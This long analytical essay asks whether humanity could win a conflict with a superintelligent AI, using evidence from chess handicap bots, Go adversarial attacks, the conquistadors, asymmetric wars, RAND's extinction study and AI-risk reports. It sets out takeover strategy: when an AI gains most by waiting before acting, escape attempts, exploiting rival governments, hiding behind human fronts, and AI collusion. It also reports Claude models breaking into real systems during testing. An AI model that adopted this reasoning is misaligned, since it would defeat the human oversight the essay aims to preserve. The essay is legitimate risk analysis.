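With about seven times as long to think, Benjamin went from one win in 77 games to winning a match by two games to one, with five draws, an improvement of about 420 rating points. Eight games are a small sample, but the results with a missing rook also show a large effect. The Jerusalem players did slightly better than grandmasters rated more than 500 points above them, because they had far more time. Kaufman's team estimates that playing slowly rather than fast is worth about 600 points to a strong human with an extra rook.

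Thinking time is probably the most worrying part of the chess evidence. Benjamin had an hour while his opponent usually moved in a second or so, and that was about enough time to make an extra knight decisive. In a conflict, an AI might think a thousand times faster than people and would not have to wait for them to move. Humans would then be playing something closer to one-minute chess, where even an extra queen was not enough for specialists in fast chess. Humans would do better with decisions made in advance, just as chess players memorise openings to save time for later.

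### Biases in the online games

Most of the bots' million games come from people who chose to play them online, so the results are not a fair sample of human ability. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games with many different handicaps, argues that the results probably overstate the bot's strength. It suggests that people who win regularly get bored and stop, or move on to a harder challenge, while people who lose keep coming back. One player played more than a thousand games.

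People also tend to copy the bot's quick pace, even when they have plenty of time left. Because the games don't affect their ratings, some resign early and start again. The analysis suggests that these effects may have made the bot seem a couple of hundred points stronger than it is.

The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems. The organisers paid prizes for wins and draws, ruled out computer help and had people play on real boards. Its results may understate the bot's strength, because 12 of the 17 players who received a rook were aged 12 to 23 and had probably improved faster than their ratings. Kaufman and his colleagues run the bots and wrote up the event, but they linked to the games, so anyone can check them.

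Even a near-beginner can beat the bots if the handicap is large enough. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in his life, played a bot that started without its bishops and knights. He won on about his tenth attempt by trading pieces and checking each of the bot's few remaining moves. That handicap is much bigger than the Stockfish experiment suggested a near-beginner would need.

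### StarCraft and Go

StarCraft is a better model of conflict than chess, because players build up an economy, cannot see most of the map and act at the same time. In January 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar won all ten games against two professional players of StarCraft II. One of them, Grzegorz Komincz, then beat a new version that had to move its view around the map as a human does. He kept flying a few units into its base and out again, and AlphaStar kept turning its whole army around to chase them. By October 2019 an improved AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players. DeepMind had limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds so that it could not win just by clicking faster.

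These games began with equal resources, so they do not test Hoel's claim about a 30-second head start. His claim is plausible early in a game, because growth compounds. If a player's economy doubles every *T* seconds, a head start of *h* seconds multiplies it by 2^(*h*/*T*). With a doubling time of one minute, a 30-second head start makes the economy 41 percent larger. An AI that had been building up before anyone noticed would gain an advantage in the same way.

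Later work on StarCraft supports the same conclusion as the chess bots. In 2023 Ruozi Huang and colleagues trained a stronger program with far less computing than AlphaStar had used. They trained other programs to search for its weaknesses and taught it to work out what its opponent was doing and respond.

Programs that play far better than any human can still have serious blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not react until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 games out of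 15 without a computer's help during play.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against this weakness, including training KataGo on such attacks and using a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

The Go result is the best evidence from games that humans could beat a much stronger opponent from an equal position. But the researchers found the trick with a lot of computing and a copy of KataGo that they could play against as often as they liked. KataGo also could not learn from repeated losses to the same trick, as a superintelligence presumably could. People would have the best chance of finding such a weakness before a conflict, while they still had a copy of the AI and could test it without letting it learn from the tests.

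### From the board to the world

Chess supports Hoel's point that no amount of skill can win from some positions. It also shows that people, including experts, can greatly overestimate how safe a lead makes them. But we can't use chess to estimate how large a lead would be enough in a real conflict. An extra queen gives a player 1.3 times as much material as the opponent, while humanity uses several hundred times as much energy as all the world's data centres. titotal himself says that 30 percent more people would be nowhere near enough, since human generals have won battles while badly outnumbered.

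The world has more open-ended rules than chess, and titotal thinks most of the differences favour the cleverer side. That side can keep secrets, invent weapons and, unlike a chess player, persuade the enemy's forces to defect. Each defector counts twice, because one side loses a unit and the other gains one. An AI could also acquire new material without taking it from its enemy, while a chess player who starts without a rook can replace it only by getting a pawn across the board.

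Because of these differences, Hoel's analogy of a lone worker on a hostile map poorly describes an AI that has time to grow. The differences help the AI much less if people discover it early, while it still depends on a few known buildings. titotal remarks that it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile" already on its way to the server farm.

People disagree about whether complexity makes skill more or less valuable. Hoel thinks that chance and numbers matter more as games get more complicated. A reader of *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argued the opposite, that a better player has more room to outplay a weaker one in chess than in tic-tac-toe, and more still in Go. In the chess games, complexity mostly helped the bots, because humans made more mistakes in complicated positions. Humans won by simplifying. In a conflict, they might do the same by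 disconnecting computers from the internet or returning to paper orders, though this would disrupt their own economies too.

Humans in a conflict could also use computers, which the Jerusalem players could not. With an extra rook and a strong ordinary engine to check their moves, even weak players should beat the bot, since they would no longer make the mistakes it relies on. This supports titotal's suggestion that people working with a less intelligent AI they could control might defeat a more intelligent one. The weaker AI would have to be good enough to spot the traps and actually be working for them, and no equivalent of Stockfish reliably shows the best move in real strategy.

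The chess results also depended a lot on practice by both sides. The bots' developers had a million games to learn from and kept removing opening moves that did badly. Xiong said he was helped by the many one-minute games he had already played against the bot that gives up its queen outright. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how another player beat the bot that gives up a knight. He tried an eighteenth-century opening again and again, losing badly at first, until the bot went into a line he knew well.

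Nobody would get that many attempts in a war for control of the world. An AI would therefore lack the trial and error that made the bots so strong, although it could still learn a great deal about human mistakes from records of past wars, frauds and elections. People have no comparable record of how a superintelligence behaves when it is fighting to win, so they would probably suffer more from the lack of practice, unless a strategy as simple as trading pieces were enough to win.

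## Evidence from wars, conquests and other species

Chess players go home after a loss. For contests in which the loser can lose everything, the best evidence comes from what humans have done to other species and to each other. Scharre's question about whether chimpanzees could win a war against humans condenses an argument with three steps:

1. Humans have power over chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent.
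2. A superintelligence would be at least as far ahead of humans.
3. So it would have the same power over humans.

Chimpanzees are in a weak position. Perhaps 170,000 to 300,000 remain in the wild, and people decide what happens to their forests. But an unarmed person locked in a cage with an adult chimpanzee would probably lose the fight, so the human advantage must depend on more than an individual's greater intelligence.

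### Shared knowledge

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes the first step. She thinks humans are powerful mostly because they share and accumulate discoveries. In her example, Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes this power to the intelligence of other people, most of whom are dead.

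Evidence from prehistory supports her view. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, yet there were still only a few million humans at the end of the last ice age. Farming, writing and guns all came later, without any great change in the brain.

Grace concludes that we should not expect an AI only somewhat smarter than a person to out-invent a society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. She makes an exception for tasks that depend on the single best mind. For example, the first AI to solve a mathematics problem that no human can solve would overtake all of humanity at that task. But building a new kind of weapon usually takes the work of many people.

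But AIs can accumulate knowledge too, and copies can share it directly. Grace largely accepts this, and her best guess is that AIs would easily beat humans at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating. Her objection is therefore strong against a single AI slightly above human level, but weak against a superintelligence with millions of copies, because the copies would themselves be a society.

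Part of her objection still applies to such a society. Some of what humanity has accumulated is in habits, or in factories whose owners could not write down everything that went into them. Using the rest takes money, a job, legal rights or somebody's trust, and people can refuse an AI any of these. Bob, for example, can order his drinks because he has a bank account. An AI can copy the written part of human culture in an afternoon, but it would have to buy, borrow or seize the physical part.

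Grace also questions whether intelligence tends to win out over other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, a modest return. Large companies pursue goals with abilities far beyond any individual's, and people have mostly kept them under control. Both comparisons are limited, because the IQ figures cover only the human range and companies are made of people who can refuse orders or quit.

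### Species that survived and species that didn't

Grace points out that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. Humans have also lost some fights with animals that they tried hard to win. In 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns fired nearly 10,000 rounds at emus that were eating farmers' wheat. They claimed fewer than 1,000 kills, and the emus stayed. In 1950 Australia released a virus that killed most of its rabbits, but the survivors passed on their resistance and rabbits are still a pest there. Eighteen countries in the Americas had eliminated the mosquito that spreads yellow fever by 1962, but it later returned to most of them.

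Eradication campaigns have succeeded where the target had no refuge. Smallpox infects only humans and its victims are easy to recognise, so health workers could find every outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. The last natural case was in 1977. People have also cleared rats from South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic, but never from a large city.

The species that survived human attacks are mostly small, fast-breeding and hard to find. Humans are large, take decades to replace a generation and show up on heat cameras. But there are eight billion humans, spread across every continent, and unlike those species they can work out what is attacking them.

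Failed eradications are evidence against human extinction, but they provide little evidence about whether a superintelligence would disempower humans. Rats have survived people's attempts to eradicate them from cities, but they have no control over how cities are run. If humans survived under a superintelligence in the same way, they would have lost the conflict.

Humans have also wiped out species without meaning to. Dutch sailors landed on Mauritius in 1598, and the dodo was extinct within about a century, partly because rats and pigs from the ships ate its eggs. Hunters killed off Steller's sea cow for its meat within 27 years of its discovery in 1741. Neither case was a war, so both fit Landry's theory of slow displacement but don't show how a conflict would go if both sides knew they were in one.

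The chimpanzee comparison also leaves out how a superintelligence would start. People would build it, read its working notes and supply its electricity, whereas chimpanzees had no comparable role in the lives of early humans. The comparison gives some reason to fear a superintelligence that no longer needs people, but it offers almost no guidance about one that still does.

### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

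Human conquests are a closer comparison, because both sides could plan, negotiate and lie. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, describes three in which a tiny force beat far larger opponents. Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro the Inca empire in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque the trading ports of the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, notes that he is not a historian.

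| | Cortés, from 1519 | Pizarro, from 1532 | Afonso, from 1506 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European force | About 500 men, 13 horses, a few cannons | 168 men | Usually about 1,000 men |
| Opponent | Empire of several million | A much bigger empire | Several rich states |
| Weapons | Steel, horses and guns, all new to the Aztecs | The same, new to the Incas | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannons |
| Epidemic | Smallpox, partway through | Before and during the invasion | None |
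| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors by 1521 | Some Inca generals | Yes, and crucial |
| Divisions to exploit | Cities that resented Aztec rule | Civil war | Local conflicts |

*Weapons* helped in all three cases, but Kokotajlo doubts that they were enough. He thinks 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, and the training to use it, would not have taken over Mexico. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he guessed that armour had mattered most to Cortés, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, though he gave that exact order only a 20 percent chance of being right. He may underrate the horses, since in Peru small groups of riders repeatedly scattered thousands of foot soldiers who had never had to stop a cavalry charge. The Incas did learn, and a later rebellion wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

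The timing suggests that *disease*, the usual rival explanation, was not the main reason Cortés won in Mexico. Smallpox spread after he had already taken the emperor hostage, ruled through him and been driven out of the capital, Tenochtitlan. It killed his allies as well as his enemies, and the final battle was still hard. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, whose sons then fought over the throne, so disease helped cause the division that Pizarro exploited. Disease played no part in Afonso's success.

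Local allies did most of the fighting in Mexico. At the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, around 1 percent of his army. The defenders had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors, so the two sides may have been roughly equal in number. The battle is therefore better evidence that a small group can end up leading a large army than that a few skilled fighters can beat one. The Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of their allies too.

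*Political division* made those alliances possible. The Spanish were also divided. The governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, and Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. Kokotajlo thinks the invaders had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, mainly because they had more practice. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Portugal had been seizing ports around Africa for decades, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

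### What an AI would share with the conquistadors

Political division is the factor an AI could most easily count on. The world has nearly 200 governments, many of them rivals, and some might accept an AI's help against a neighbour, as the city of Tlaxcala accepted Spanish help against Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo suggests picturing a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers who turn out to be in charge when the war ends. Human allies would also give the AI the soldiers and factories it lacked.

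A superintelligence would find it harder to keep human allies if they knew what it was. The Tlaxcalans had never heard of Spain before Cortés arrived and could not have known what it would become. People today have read about Cortés and have been arguing about AI takeover for decades. But a government losing a war might take the risk anyway, and an AI that hid behind a company or a human front would not need anyone to knowingly trust a machine.

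Cortés brought his own armour and horses, but an AI would start without weapons and have to get them from people. Kokotajlo thinks better software might be enough, such as programs that fly drones, aim missile defences or break into computers, but these work only for a side that has drones and missiles to control. An AI also would not bring a disease by accident, as the Spanish did. It would be immune to any germ, but an epidemic would kill the people who kept its power stations running.

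The conquistadors also had bases in Cuba and Spain that the Aztecs could not reach, whereas an AI's data centres would stand in countries that its opponents governed, at least at first. This is probably the largest difference between the cases, and it favours humans. Knowledge of the opponent, however, favours the AI. Cortés arrived knowing almost nothing about Mexico, but an AI would begin with most of what people have written about themselves.

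The Spanish and the Aztecs were the same species, so the conquests do not directly test how much a lead in pattern complexity helps. They show that a group with very little energy and material, and no superhuman ability, can win by using other people's forces for its own ends. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo used the comparison against what he called a "simplistic model" of military takeover. He had read some history books by then, and his overall view had not changed. The conquests do refute the idea that a side must start with more power than everyone else combined to win.

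### Two centuries of unequal wars

Three conquests are too few to show how often weaker sides win. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted 200 wars between very unequal sides from 1800 to 2003. The weaker side won 28.5 percent of them.

He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers have other commitments, and kept the wars in which it was still at least five times the weaker side's. Multiplying makes the gap sound larger than it is. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy counts as ten times as strong before the halving, and so qualifies. The United States in Vietnam was far above the threshold, with roughly ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its troops.

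Arreguín-Toft's 2001 article of the same title attributes the results to strategy. A *direct* strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually in open battle. An *indirect* strategy aims to break the enemy's will to fight, through guerrilla warfare if the side using it is weak or attacks on civilians if it is strong. The stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63 percent of those in which they used different kinds. Wars in which the strategies differed also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years compared with 2.7.

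The table shows how the results and the strategies changed. The last column comes from the article, which used a slightly different set of wars.

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side | Sides used opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% | 22.2% |

The change in strategies is too small to explain much of the trend. If the weaker side had won 24 percent of wars with matching approaches and 63 percent of the others in every period, its share of victories would have risen from about 26 percent in the first period to 33 percent in the last. It actually rose from 12 percent to 51 percent. Souva (2007), in a review of *How the Weak Win Wars*, adds that armies don't choose strategies at random. Terrain, technology and the type of government influence the choice, and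 may also influence who wins.

*Rage Against the Machines* (2009) offers another explanation for the trend. It argues that armies became mechanised after the First World War, and that soldiers who drove through villages in armoured vehicles learned less about who the insurgents were than soldiers who lived among the local people. An AI's army would be entirely mechanised, but it might not have this weakness, because the AI could learn about people from their phones and cameras.

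The figures also depend on the definition of victory and the date of the count. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, so 51 percent is a high estimate of how often the weaker side got what it wanted. His totals add up only if the recent wars in Afghanistan and Iraq were victories for the United States and its allies, but the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021.

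By this measure, humanity would be much the stronger side at the start of a conflict, since an AI has no population and no army. The record would then suggest that the AI had some chance of winning anyway. If the AI had already taken control of most of the world's machines, humans would be the weaker side, and the record would suggest the same about them. How good their chance would be depends on why strong sides lose.

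### Losing the will to fight

The classic explanation for why great powers lose small wars is that they give up. Andrew Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, starts by noting that the Algerian and Vietnamese rebels could not invade France or the United States. The war was total for the rebels, who were fighting an occupier, but limited for the great power, so it had to compete with every other use of money and men. At the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, less than 0.25% of Americans were serving there.

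A weaker side can therefore win without destroying the enemy's army, if it survives and keeps inflicting losses. When the Vietminh captured the French base at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, only 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina were involved, but the defeat left the French government unable to continue the war. In Algeria the French army crushed the rebels in the capital, partly by using torture. This turned many people in France against the war, and the French gave up within four years.

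Arreguín-Toft objects that Mack's account does not explain why the weak have won more often over time, and that strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital, as Britain did in South Africa in 1899. Voter fatigue does not fully explain why strong states lose, either. Zhukov, in *Evaluating Success in Counterinsurgency, 1804-2000*, studied almost 200 insurgencies and found some support for the view that democracies are more likely than other governments to defeat them.

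A superintelligence that had become the stronger side might have no will to wear down in this way, because it would have no voters, conscripts or families waiting for them. It would also have nowhere to withdraw to, since its machines would be on the same planet as its enemies, and losing might mean being erased. Similarly, Mack expected white settlers in Africa to be "a more formidable enemy" than the far stronger country that had sent them, because they could not go home as easily as a French conscript could.

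Guerrilla warfare also relies on the enemy holding back. Arreguín-Toft notes that guerrillas leave their farms and families exposed, and that the strategy can fail against an attacker willing to destroy the population that supports it. In the Caucasus, Russia failed for decades to subdue mountain fighters who struck from the forests. It finally cut down the trees and shelled the strongholds, and by 1859 resistance was collapsing. An AI that neither needed nor cared about people would have even less reason for restraint.

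The white governments of Rhodesia and South Africa, which Mack thought would be especially hard to defeat, gave way to majority rule in 1980 and 1994. Guerrilla war, strikes and foreign sanctions all contributed, and both economies depended on black workers. Until robots could do the work, needing human labour might restrain an AI in a similar way, even if nothing could tire it.

Mack's mechanism could also work in the AI's favour early on, while humanity was the stronger side. Suppose governments had shut down most data centres to deprive a rogue AI of computing power, and for a year nothing happened. Companies would be losing money, hospitals would be short of software, and each country would suspect its rivals of switching their machines back on. People who believed their survival was at stake might hold out, as Britain did in 1940. If they came to see the danger as remote, the AI could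 win by staying hidden until they gave up the shutdown.

### The expeditions that failed

People remember Cortés because he won, so cases like his may be a biased sample. Kokotajlo denies picking his cases to suit his argument. He points out that all three conquerors came from one small region in one short period, that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that he found Afonso only after guessing that a third such case must exist. This makes pure luck an unlikely explanation. But a search for successful conquerors will find some, and the same region and century also produced many who failed.

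Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 400 men. Four of the men who marched inland reached Mexico City eight years later. In 1539 Hernando de Soto, who had grown rich with Pizarro in Peru, began leading about 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States. He and nearly half of his men died there, and the expedition conquered nothing. Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513. In Chile the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553, learned to fight on horseback and kept much of their land for another three centuries.

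If 60 expeditions each had a 5 percent chance of conquering an empire, about three would succeed, and history books would mostly cover those three. Their victories would prove that a small force can win, but not that the next one probably will. This distinction matters less if many AIs make attempts and a single defeat would be final for humans, but a list of famous victories doesn't include the number of attempts or the chance that each would succeed.

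To get a fair sample, historians could list every armed expedition that left Spain or Portugal between, say, 1490 and 1600, including those that starved or sank, and decide what counts as success before looking up the results. For each expedition, they would record the numbers on both sides, the allies, the epidemics and whether the defenders had met Europeans before. Even a careful list would probably miss some failures, because expeditions that vanished left fewer documents.

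Researchers have come closer to this for modern insurgencies. Small Wars Journal describes a RAND study that compared all 71 insurgencies begun and completed since the Second World War. Arreguín-Toft's list also includes defeats, but it covers only wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. Weak sides that expect to be crushed often submit without fighting, so the wars that do happen are disproportionately those in which the weaker side saw some hope. The 28.5 percent win rate for weak sides in the list therefore probably overstates their chances in general.

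To be very informative about AI, a sample would also need cases in which the attacker lived among the defenders and depended on them for food and supplies. Coups and palace revolts may fit that description better than invasions from overseas, because plotters start with few weapons of their own and rely on other people's soldiers to obey them. Failed plots are hard to count too, because the ones that governments never discovered left no record.

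## How a conflict would start and what would count as winning

How large a lead a superintelligence would need depends on what it wanted and what humans were trying to prevent. Cortés wanted an empire whose people would pay him, so killing everyone in Mexico would have been a failure. The Mapuche in Chile only had to keep their land to succeed.

### What each side could win

| Outcome | What it takes |
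|---|---|
| Humanity dies out | The AI must reach virtually everyone, and its machines must keep running afterwards |
| Humanity lives but loses power for good | The AI must stop people from organising against it, and keep enough robots or willing workers |
| The AI survives | At least one copy must stay out of reach and eventually find a computer to run on |
| Humans destroy the AI | People must find and erase every copy |
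| Humans hold out | Some societies must keep governing themselves, with food, power and communications that the AI cannot cut off |

Extinction is the hardest of these outcomes for an AI to bring about. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. It would also have to overcome people's ability to learn about the threat and respond.

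Disempowering humanity would take less than causing its extinction, because the AI could leave most people alive and even at work. It could ignore a remote village, but it would have to control what people need to act together, such as communications, weapons and electricity. It would also have to keep that control indefinitely, whereas it would only have to cause extinction once.

Bare survival is the easiest goal for an AI, so humans would find it very hard to destroy one. Suppose the AI has 1,000 copies, and people have a 99 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find every copy is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If people missed any, they would have to keep guarding the world's large computers.

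If an AI survived while humans held out, neither side would have won yet, and a long stand-off would favour whichever side was growing faster. An AI with its own robot factories would gain from the delay, while one hiding on a few rented servers would probably lose ground as people got better at finding it.

### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are so adaptable, numerous and widespread. They then looked for scenarios that would disprove it. They considered whether an AI could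 cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

The team considered nuclear war, disease and climate change. It concluded that nuclear weapons probably could not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, they would produce less smoke than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

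The team could not rule out extinction from an engineered pandemic. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave only 8,000, the disease would have to kill 999,999 people in every million. The team thought engineered diseases might come close to this. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.

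Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But the team could not rule out extinction from a deliberate industrial effort to heat the planet much further with gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. An AI would have to hide that effort from international monitoring.

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need for any of these plans:

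- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going after society collapsed, since killing the last survivors would take further work

RAND's team concluded that an AI without all four would fail. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the study found AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

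The study is good evidence that even a determined AI would find it difficult to cause human extinction, but it is no evidence that extinction is impossible. It covered only known threats, so it does not test the claim that a superintelligence would invent new ones. It also provides little evidence about disempowerment.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI that had already taken control would not need to hurry. It would have billions of years to carry out its plans, and people could not outlast it in isolated communities. This is a fair criticism of studying extinction as a single attack on a world that humans still control. But it assumes the AI has already won, so it concerns what would happen to humans after a defeat, not how likely a defeat is.

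### Acting early or waiting

Humans can use almost all their advantages against an AI that they discover early, while they can still cut its power. A patient AI would avoid this by behaving well until it was ready. Whether waiting is the better strategy depends on how likely the AI is to last that long.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of winning if it acts now, and that its chance would rise to 90 percent over four years. But each year it waits, there is some risk that people will discover it, replace it or switch it off. The last three columns of the table show its overall chance of winning at three levels of that risk.

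| When it acts | Chance of winning if still running | 20% yearly risk | 50% yearly risk | 80% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After 1 year | 30% | 24% | 15% | 6% |
| After 2 years | 60% | 38% | 15% | 2% |
| After 3 years | 80% | 41% | 10% | 1% |
| After 4 years | 90% | 37% | 6% | under 1% |

If the yearly risk is 20 percent, the AI does best to wait three years. If it is 80 percent, the AI does best to act immediately, even though it will probably lose.

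An AI could face pressure to act soon because AI companies release new models every few months, and its successor might have different aims. If it expected another company's AI to take control first, it would have to act before that AI was ready. Better detection methods would also give it a reason to hurry.

The pressure would be much weaker if the successor shared the AI's aims, since the AI could then leave the successor to pursue them. It would also be weaker if the AI had already copied itself somewhere its makers could not reach. An early move might therefore be an escape attempt, which requires far less than a takeover attempt. If the escape failed and people noticed, they would have the warning that a patient AI tries to avoid giving them.

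### How soon people notice

Recent incidents at Anthropic show that people can overlook serious misbehaviour for months, even when the AI doesn't try to hide it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems while being tested on their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

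Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case from January, which Anthropic found in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The delay is worrying because a hostile AI could do a lot in seven months. But Anthropic had kept the records and could go back to them. An AI running on its maker's computers leaves such records unless it can alter them. If it escapes to someone else's computers, it may leave none that its maker can read.

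Detecting a break-in is also easier than learning what an AI would do given the chance. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way to measure whether more powerful AIs might try to seize control. Companies report how their models behave in tests, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. The evaluation group METR ran a pilot assessment of this kind of risk inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

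Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued in detail that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that conflict with what their makers intend. It argued that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm in many cases. It also acknowledged that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grew and models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed.

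Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively brief and relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

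Limited capability is a poor long-term safeguard, because AI companies are working to make their models more capable. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Humans would therefore probably win a conflict with today's systems, but the reviews give little reason to expect the same result against much more capable ones.

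### AIs on the human side

Humans already use AI to watch AI. The first stage of Anthropic's scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed them. A person reading one a minute would need about 77 years of full-time work. The scan found the four known incidents again, so Claude was at least willing and able to report these cases of misbehaviour by Claude models. A model that wanted to protect its copies might not have reported them, and a company could reduce that risk by having another developer's model review the transcripts too.

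The outcome of an open conflict would depend mainly on how far the hostile AI was ahead of other AIs. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a decisive military advantage means an advantage over every other leading AI system and every plausible coalition of armies and AIs, as well as over today's armies. They think this is likely only if capabilities jump very suddenly. If progress is gradual, other developers will have systems nearly as good, and humans could use them against the hostile AI if those systems followed instructions.

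The other AIs could also join the enemy. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers how they might organise. They could vote online, pool money in digital currencies, and launch cyberattacks against AIs that broke the rules. They might begin with something small, such as a strike at a company that employed them, and only later create anything like a government. He adds that they could fight without a government, as guerrillas do in a civil war.

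A plot would be hard to keep secret if many different AIs had to take part. Suppose 100 AIs must all keep a plot secret, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The plot stays secret only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) if they decide independently, but 99 percent of the time if they are copies of one model and all decide the same way. This supports Goldstein's suggestion that people should keep AIs with very different designs, because such AIs would find it harder to cooperate. He borrows an example from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, in which one man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty because nobody can organise a charge.

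AIs with different designs may still have similar weaknesses if developers train them on similar data. A clever AI could also offer other AIs something they wanted, or deceive them about what they were helping with. Humans could make offers too, and would have more to give at first.

### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons allow a much weaker country to deter a stronger one. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so. They conclude that even a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine the other side's ability to retaliate.

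Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for example by crippling their infrastructure with cyberattacks, but could not prevent nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent retaliation, perhaps by finding every hidden submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down the missiles.

Reaching a strategic monopoly would take near-perfect performance. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and its enemy can stop each with 99 percent reliability. The chance that none gets through is about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰). For a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, the enemy would need 99.965 percent reliability. These figures assume that the warheads succeed or fail independently, but disabling the system that gives the launch order might stop all of them at once. A superintelligence would therefore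 look for such common weaknesses.

Deterrence would probably work less well against an AI acting alone than against a state with a powerful AI, because the lone AI would have no citizens to lose and people might not know where it was. Goldstein notes that data centres may be in cities, so attacking them with nuclear weapons could kill enormous numbers of people. An AI would have good reason to doubt that governments would carry out a threat to do this.

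An AI that still needed human industry would have more to lose from a nuclear war, which would destroy power stations, chip factories and the people who run them. Humans could use nuclear weapons to stop such an AI from gaining anything worth having, but they would ruin themselves in the process, and neither side would win.

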